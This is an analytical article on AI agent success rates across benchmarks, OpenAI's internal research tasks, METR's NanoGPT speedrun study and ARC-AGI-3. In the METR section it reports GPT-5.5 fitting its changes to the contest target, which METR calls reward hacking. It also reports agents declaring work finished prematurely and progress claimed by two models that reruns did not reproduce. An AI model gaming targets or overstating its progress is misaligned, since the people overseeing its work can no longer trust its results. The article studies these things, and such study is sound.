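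The results had improved a lot by November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, having completed 45.9% of 122 public tasks in full. Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro each completed 43.4%. The set of tasks had changed since the first results, so the top score is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. But an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 30.3% of the new set, so much of the increase probably comes from better models.

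Agents do about as well on some shorter office tasks. AutomationBench tests them on business workflows in simulated apps, where they must follow company rules and deal with misleading records, and automatically checks the final result. Anthropic reports scores of 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Agents have scored much lower on financial work. MBABench 2.0 tests how well agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and the best pass rate Snorkel AI lists is 15.8%, by GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The same model passed 7.9% in ChatGPT. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents receive 50 tax assignments with a total of 1,789 files and have to find problems that the client may have overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, earning at least 95% of the marks, the threshold for a pass, in 10.8% of attempts.

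### Software changes

A program can pass its tests and still be badly written, hard to maintain or full of unrelated changes. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, therefore assesses whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the original tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

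In a typical task, the agent receives a copy of the project's code and one problem to fix. The graders run tests the agent has not seen. They also use a maintainer's checklist, which covers whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Version 1.1 had 150 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

On FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores may not equal the share of changes that maintainers would accept. In version 1.1, the headline figure was the average checklist score over five runs, with a zero for any run that failed an essential requirement, and version 2.0 may use the same method.

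Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, uses only automatic tests. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on the newest version, at 67.2%, compared with 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged only 35.4% on ShellBench, so success at command-line work poorly predicts how well a model handles everyday requests.

### Web browsers and desktop software

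OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can use a computer as a person does, by reading the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. It has 108 long tasks on a working desktop and its web applications. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours per task, and each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent can take up to 500 steps and completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

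The best result Snorkel AI lists is 44.3% of tasks completed, by Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. At the lower "high" effort setting, the same model completed 36.9%.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* now lists all 108 tasks publicly under an open-source licence, but they were probably not public when Anthropic gathered most of the training data for Claude Opus 5.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Claude Opus 5's knowledge cutoff, the date its main training data ends, as May 2026, shortly before OSWorld 2.0 came out. This does not completely rule out exposure to the published tasks, because developers can add material later in training. Later models had more opportunity to learn from them.

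The newest results come from a revised version, OSWorld 2.1, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%. This score includes partial credit, so it can't be compared with the 44.3%. An agent could score 89.3% by completing most tasks perfectly or by making a small mistake in almost every one.

### The results side by side

Several of these tests run each task more than once, but only to estimate the first-attempt rate more precisely. *APEX-Agents* (2026) averages results over eight runs of each of its 480 office tasks, and *sudo L7* (2026) averages results over three runs of 60 difficult coding tasks.

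| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Retries allowed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | 100 everyday requests | Meeting every criterion, including safety | None; three separate runs per setting | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | About 240 freelance projects | Work acceptable as a commissioned job | Apparently none | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 professional projects | Full marks | None | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
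| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 tax assignments | At least 95% of the marks | None | 10.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software fixes (150 in version 1.1) | A change that maintainers would accept | None; version 1.1 averaged five runs | 49.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 desktop and web tasks | Passing every checkpoint | None; up to 500 steps | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5 |

### Why the rates differ so much

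Part of the difference comes from task length, as on METR's tasks. The projects in the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam can take professionals days, and the best agents complete fewer than half of them. ShellBench's tasks are much shorter, with a median run of one to three minutes, depending on the harness.

Task length doesn't reliably predict success across different kinds of work, though. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 predicts a success rate of about 77% on METR tasks that take a person 1.6 hours. The newer Claude Opus 5 completed only 44.3% of OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about that long. Having to read a screen and pass about 27 checkpoints probably makes those tasks harder for an agent than their length suggests.

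Success rates are also much lower under strict grading. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 77.4% of the available credit on Agents' Last Exam, but full marks on only 45.9% of tasks. The difference was even larger on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office projects with thousands of source files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model in mid-2026, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

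Koc and colleagues measured the effect of strict grading by rescoring the same work with fewer criteria. GPT-6 Astra's rate on ShellBench rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when they removed the criteria about naming sources, and to 74.7% when they also removed those about outdated information. The first change mostly lets incomplete notes pass, but the second lets some real errors pass. For example, an agent that relies on an old record may send someone to a closed restaurant.

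Under all-or-nothing grading, a task counts as failed if any requirement is missed. That is about right for plans that any uncorrected mistake would ruin, but too harsh for plans that can survive a few flaws. Most real plans probably fall somewhere in between, so neither the strict rate nor the partial score gives their odds of success.

Unclear instructions are another source of failure. A Terminal-Bench task states what the agent must produce, while a ShellBench request leaves much of the relevant information scattered across the user's files. The Decoder reported that stronger models on AA-Briefcase met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could find only by combining several sources. It is hard to tell from these results how much clearer instructions would help, because the tests also differ in many other ways.

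Agents are also better in some fields than others. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 earned roughly 55% to 85% of the credit in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect this is partly because training includes far more practice with coding tools than with specialised professional software.

People who build tests usually choose tasks that are difficult for current agents. ShellBench's developers tested their tasks on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 and considered the difficulty before accepting them. Once agents score highly on a test, a harder one tends to replace it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which Vals AI has since replaced with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the same model scored 64.8%.

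This makes it easy to underestimate progress. PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* reported that the best agent in an early test, using the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of 175 tasks at a simulated software company. GPT-5.5 also completed 24% of the Berkeley tasks in 2026, but those came from projects that had taken professionals days or weeks. A success rate near 50% on a new test partly reflects how its makers chose the tasks, and agents may do much better on the easier work the makers left out.

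## How often do agents succeed at research work?

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, finished an estimated 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Benchmark time horizons suggest much higher rates. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would finish more than 70% of each group if its success rate fell with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's did. But OpenAI's figures come from work its staff needed done, which nobody had selected or tidied up for a test.

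### How OpenAI judges its agents

In its first post on the subject, from September 2026, OpenAI examined how members of its research organisation used coding agents. It grouped their tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a rough measure of difficulty, and used an AI agent (an "agentic classifier") to judge whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find evidence of the real outcome, and left out uncertain cases. It also dropped from its graph any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

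Leaving out uncertain cases can move a success rate in either direction. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. As Lee notes, people in real workplaces may not agree on whether a finished task is good. Tasks they disagree on are probably harder to classify, so OpenAI's rates may mostly describe work with a clear result. The tasks also include a lot of engineering and support work, because OpenAI calls anyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

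Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. These successes were not unaided first attempts, because the person may have spotted a mistake the agent had missed or told it something it could not find out.

If, say, 60% of these longer tasks succeeded, then fewer than 30% of the tasks succeeded without human intervention. The agents' unaided success rate could be somewhat higher than that, since people sometimes step in unnecessarily, but it would probably still be well below 60%.

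### Success by length and type of task

OpenAI's November update gives rates for work that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* explains that the agents completed these tasks without human intervention, so the reported rates are much closer to first-attempt rates. They may still be slightly too high, because a researcher whose agent fails can start a new session with a clearer request, using what they learned from the first. TechRadar also reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier missed some of these mistakes, the true rates are lower.

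Success depended at least as much on the type of work as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more OpenAI success rates, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure between August and October.

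OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% unaided success rate on much shorter tasks, because an intern can ask for help and doesn't have to succeed every time. OpenAI's staff clearly find the agents useful. When the company asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save a lot of time, because researchers can discard its bad results.

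### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures and a similar chart from Google DeepMind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google published its chart in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the agents are improving.

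Naam compares these lengths with 80% time horizons that he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with each rise of about five points on the index. He estimates a horizon of nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the company's figure in the comparison, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times longer.

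Those benchmark figures are extrapolations. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of about four hours is only 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Newer models are more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, so the best estimate of the gap is probably between these multiples and Naam's.

The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. Applying METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October rates, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups, gives an estimated 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure, though partly by luck, because his includes an adjustment. The estimated 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. That gap is about twelvefold, much smaller than Naam's 33-fold gap at 80%.

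The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. On these estimates, the 50% horizon at OpenAI doubled roughly every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted. But two data points are too few to tell whether the curve fits, and a 16-minute task is much shorter than any in the two groups. The 50% estimates are more trustworthy because they are closer to the data.

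### How much of the gap is real?

Some of the gap arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, unlike METR's testers. Naam argues that even a tenfold difference in speed would leave much of the gap unexplained. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google, but it would remove nearly all of the twelvefold gap at 50% success.

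This correction applies only if OpenAI's time estimates refer to a specialist, and OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take. An AI model probably made the estimates, so they could also be badly wrong. In *WeirdML time horizons*, language models estimated how long people would need for a set of machine-learning problems, and their figures were much too high for the three problems that the author also estimated himself. METR found the opposite when it asked a model to estimate the work behind six improvements to a training program. The total was about 37% too low, and for one improvement the model estimated about seven hours where the contributor reported 40. If OpenAI's estimates are too high, its tasks are really shorter and the gap is larger than Naam thinks, but if they are too low, the gap is smaller.

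Researchers' requests can also be vague or impossible, whereas METR gives agents clear instructions. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall. With a curve as shallow as OpenAI's, it can complete 89% only on tasks about a third as long as those on which it can complete 80%. Naam's 16 minutes already includes an allowance for ambiguous requests, unsolvable ones and faulty tools, but his figure for Google appears to be unadjusted. Neither figure is precise, because a small change in the allowance changes the result a lot.

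The trend is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If agents succeeded at 79% of run monitoring tasks and 25% of serving code tasks, an equal mix of the two would average 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the work, the average would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September post shows large increases in monitoring and technical help between January and August, and agents do well at both. But researchers also delegated more complex work, which would have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

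The gap between benchmarks and everyday research is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Some of it reflects difficulties that benchmarks leave out on purpose, such as unclear goals, broken tools, and having to decide whether something is possible before spending time on it. An agent carrying out a real plan would face these difficulties, so the failures they cause should count when assessing single-attempt plans.

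AI may contribute a lot to research even if agents rarely succeed unaided. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research was probably the main reason. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research process as a whole, though agents are automating some parts of it. People choose the tasks and check the results at all three companies, so any speed-up is weak evidence of how agents would do on their own.

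### What an agent achieves for the same money

Much research can't be scored as pass or fail. A team that wants to train a model faster, for example, can always look for another small improvement, so it is more useful to measure how much improvement the team gets for its money. In an experiment published in July, METR (2026) compared agents with people on this basis. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

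METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight powerful chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. At least one technique from the contest, an improved training method called Muon, is now used to train much larger models. In an earlier note, METR (2026) reported that the contest credits AI agents with four recent records.

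To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster. From these interviews and a language model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR thinks the true cost could be much higher or lower, and its estimate probably leaves out some human effort, such as background reading and conversations between contributors.

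METR then ran agents based on six models, all starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 chips for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of those experiments. It could test its ideas as often as it liked. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the reruns did not reproduce any of it. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table shows the two best.

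| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed improvement | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the improvement good enough to adopt | About 60% | About 50% |

METR's central estimate is that $10,000 of human work would make training about 4% faster, compared with 1.5% for the better agent. But Claude Opus 4.8's horizon ranges from $120 to $14,400 depending on the assumed cost of human work, so the dollar figures are less reliable than the confirmed improvements.

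The last row reflects the judgement of the contest's maintainer, who reviewed each change. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying timings in its own logs. He described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs", meaning small adjustments to settings that would help little with other models. Some worked only because they were closely fitted to the contest's target. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped training part of the network once the network had almost reached the target. METR considers such tricks a form of reward hacking.

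Even if an agent is worth more than a person for the first $1,000, running it ten times won't produce ten times the gain. METR explains that an agent quickly finds the easy improvements, which leaves none for a second agent with the same ability. People work more slowly but can find harder ones. In the experiment, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions, most of them different combinations of a few settings.

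The conditions were in some ways much easier than those of a single-attempt plan. Agents lost nothing when an idea failed, and they could measure their progress at any time. Human contributors relied on the same freedom and spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Even so, METR had to prompt its agents to keep going, because they often declared the job finished before trying very hard. The false progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would matter more in a plan without reruns, since later steps could depend on an improvement that did not exist.

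The experiment measured agents working alone and probably understates what the best agents can do now. METR thinks its harness was wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though it doubts that a better one would greatly increase the final improvement. Earlier agents had already contributed to the starting record, which left fewer easy gains. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, so newer models may well find more original improvements here too.

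METR also started some agents from a much older record of about five minutes, but found that the models' training data included material about later records. Those agents could appear to discover improvements that they were partly reproducing from that data. METR believes this did not happen in the main experiment, because the models did not seem to have information about any records after their starting point, so it counts their gains of 1% to 1.5% as real discoveries.

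## Does success survive when the task is unlike anything in training?

Agents can now succeed at some unfamiliar tasks on the first attempt. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of dozens of small puzzle games while playing them, and completed nearly all of them in about half as many moves as a typical person. Six months earlier, the best models had scored less than 1% on the same test. But players can recover from most mistakes in these games, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Many other tests use tasks that are closer to the models' training than they appear.

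### How a test can be more familiar than it looks

A test's problems or their answers may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Even if every problem is new, the developer may have trained the model on thousands of similar ones. Someone who knows the test may also have designed the harness around it, so part of the score reflects that person's insight.

Contamination was a main reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding test it had published in August 2024. The test's 500 problems come from bug reports in 12 public Python projects, and a person fixed each bug at the time. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix. Tests the model can't see check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

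OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes faults in those tests. Engineers re-examined 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, the tests for one problem import a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report never mentions, so a model that fixes the bug with a differently named function fails. These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

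GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem report did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the web software involved, had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID.

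OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how much this raised their scores. We can make a rough estimate from the 31 near-impossible problems, which make up 6.2% of the set. If GPT-5.2 solved them only from memory, contamination added about six percentage points to its score. The real figure could be lower if the model guessed some of the missing details, or higher if memory also helped it solve fair problems.

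Epoch AI now labels the benchmark *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". METR had used the same problems to check its time-horizon trend, so contamination may explain some of the very fast growth it found on them.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. When OpenAI questioned models about those problems, it found fewer and less serious leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Writing new problems and keeping most of them private, as with ShellBench, gives better protection against leaks, but models can still be trained on similar problems.

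### Practice on similar problems

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both, keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private, so a model should not be able to memorise their answers.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could get around this by having a model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, checking the solutions with a program and training on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, some of the invented puzzles would closely resemble the private ones. The foundation believes something like this has happened, deliberately or not. It points to a run in which Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt neither named the test nor explained its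 colour code.

The foundation also tested how far a harness carries over to new tasks. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses while they could see only three games from its next test, then tried the harnesses on games they had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on two of these without a harness. With a harness from Duke University, it scored 97.1% on a variant of one and still 0% on the other. Someone who had tested it only on the first game would have badly overestimated how well it handles unfamiliar games.

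### Games without instructions

The foundation released that next test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games, which the foundation calls environments. Each uses a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Nothing changes until the agent acts. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last move.

The agent receives no rules and no description of the goal. The foundation's original prompt told it only that it was playing a game and should try to win. It has to press keys and watch what happens to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to discover that the container must be lined up first, and that the aim is to copy a picture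 in the corner.

The foundation gave the games no written rules because an agent in a new situation usually has to find out for itself how things work. With written rules, the games would mostly test planning. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and close copies of existing games, so that knowledge from training would help as little as possible. The first level of each game is easy and teaches the controls. *Schema* (2026) explains that later levels combine what the player has learned into harder puzzles. The 25 public games have 183 levels in total.

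The foundation does not use the public games for official scores. It has 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. Both sets are harder than the public games and deliberately differ from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. Its statement that humans score 100% therefore means that each game was solved by at least two people, though an average person might not solve them all. The games are also short, with successful human attempts taking a median of about eight minutes.

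Scores depend on how many actions an agent uses as well as on whether it finishes. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels. Later levels count for more, and an agent can't get full marks for a game unless it completes every level. A score of 100% on the whole test means the agent finished every level of every game and was, on balance, at least as efficient as the person.

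### From under 1% to 100%

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.5%. The Decoder's article explains some of the early failures, using the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In the paint game, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered rotating and pouring by its sixth step, but never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout, an old arcade game with a bat and ball, and wasted its moves on that theory. The models often identified what a single action did, but could not combine these observations to understand how the game worked.

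Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that uses OpenAI's own settings. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

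| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

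The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure, 81.2%, and also reports scores for Gemini 4 Argon.

The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. In the standard setup, only the notes it writes carry over. With the provider's settings, the harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses the record when it gets too long. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its reasoning effort, but with OpenAI's settings it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level.

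The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute about these settings, after OpenAI used them to run GPT-5.6 Sol and reported 38.3%. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. By that standard, the 100% score does not come from tuning the harness to the games. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the provider's settings are probably closer to how people would use an agent for real work.

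GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need far more exploration than a person. The model wrote compact notes in its own algebra-like notation, recording where each control was, how long each moving part was and which moves to make in which order. ARC Prize found that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out a game.

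### What a perfect score leaves open

These results are strong evidence that an agent can learn new rules within a single attempt, from few examples and without further training. That weakens one assumption of the no-practice objection, that competence requires a very large number of examples. But the games differ from a single-attempt plan in ways that make them much easier.

The most important difference is how much a mistake matters. Some games have an undo button, and the human testers could restart the current level whenever they liked. A wrong move usually reduces efficiency only a little. If a person needs 50 actions for a level and an agent needs 55, the agent scores 83%. GPT-6 Astra typically needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, so it could make a fair number of wrong moves and still get full marks. In a plan with no restart, one of those moves might end the attempt,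 and the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't measure how often that would happen.

In these games, the same action in the same situation also always has the same result, so an agent can learn a rule from one careful trial. Chance and other people's reactions make this much harder in most real settings, where it may also take months to find out whether an action worked. ARC Prize says that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world, and that a perfect score does not prove that a system has general intelligence.

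Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, finds the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can build models of new environments. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks. Some evidence supports this view. GPT-6 Astra completed only 62.5% of ShellBench's everyday requests on the first attempt, although those tasks are much closer to what people normally ask of an agent. In the reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz collected, several users praised its work on hard mathematics, but staff at the company Every, who tried it on their own projects, said it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish.

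It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games still were by late 2026. The foundation had published a preview in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to create similar games and train on them. Even systems with no general ability can do fairly well if they are prepared for a specific kind of game. A small neural network from the company Tufa Labs won the preview competition with 12.58%, mostly by searching for moves that changed the screen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition, in which entrants built agents to play these games, with 72.56%. Its games were private, so the agents could not have memorised them, but the agents' designers knew what kind of game to expect.

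### New combinations of familiar skills

Many unfamiliar tasks combine familiar parts in a new way. An agent may know how to do each part and still fail to put them together, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the paint game. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 test the ability to combine parts, and the high scores suggest that newer models are much better at it.

Claude Opus 5 stood out less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to a comparison The Decoder made when the model came out in July. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, against about 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. On Witness, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and it improved on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

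The individual games suggest that familiarity is one reason. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8.

Ning says one would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained the model on games of this kind. ARC Prize attributed the improvement on its own test to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right. A lower score on one game is weak evidence, and Ning's results can't show what data Anthropic used. They also predate GPT-6 Astra, which may handle unusual combinations better. But the comparison shows why a large gain on one set of new games may not carry over fully to another, even when both sets are private.

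Recent results in mathematics are harder to explain by practice on the same problems. Faisal notes that the ARC Prize team cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. No training data could have contained the answer. But a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and check the final proof before publishing it, so the proof shows that AI can help people do something new, but not how often AI would succeed on its first attempt.

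### Simple questions with small changes

Models can also fail on tasks that look familiar. In November 2026, Google launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions with text or images that cover 20 basic abilities. In an example from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter in each word.

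The exam measures whether a model gets such questions, and slight variations of them, right every time. This is close to the all-attempts success rate, except that the question changes a little between attempts. A model that has memorised one answer, or learned a shortcut that happens to produce it, may fail when a detail changes.

Google says leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before the launch. It is asking the public to submit, by 15 December, everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This will keep the exam difficult, but a low score on the new questions would exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary ones. Because each question needs only an answer, the exam doesn't test whether an agent would notice and correct the same mistake during a longer task.

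## How do errors add up as a task gets longer?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail most tasks that need 100 correct steps in a row. People often use this arithmetic to explain why agents do worse on longer tasks. In METR's data, however, success falls more slowly with length than the arithmetic predicts, probably in large part because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Several curves fit the data about equally well, but the predicted success rates for very short and very long tasks depend heavily on which curve is used.

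### The rule for independent steps

A critical step is one whose failure makes the whole task fail unless the agent repairs it. To finish a task with n critical steps, an agent has to get the first one right, then the second, and so on. Its chance of success is the chance of getting the first step right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first went well, and so on to the last. If all these chances equal the same number p, the per-step success rate, the product is

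pⁿ

| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task drops below one half at 69 steps. They treat this calculation only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one step can affect the next.

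They also give a simple model of recovery, with invented numbers. At each step, an agent that is on track has a 3% chance of making a mistake. While the mistake remains, each further step has a 5% chance of making it irreversible. An agent that never repairs its mistakes has about a 10% chance of getting through 100 steps without an irreversible failure. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the mistake at each step, its chance of getting through rises to about 60%.

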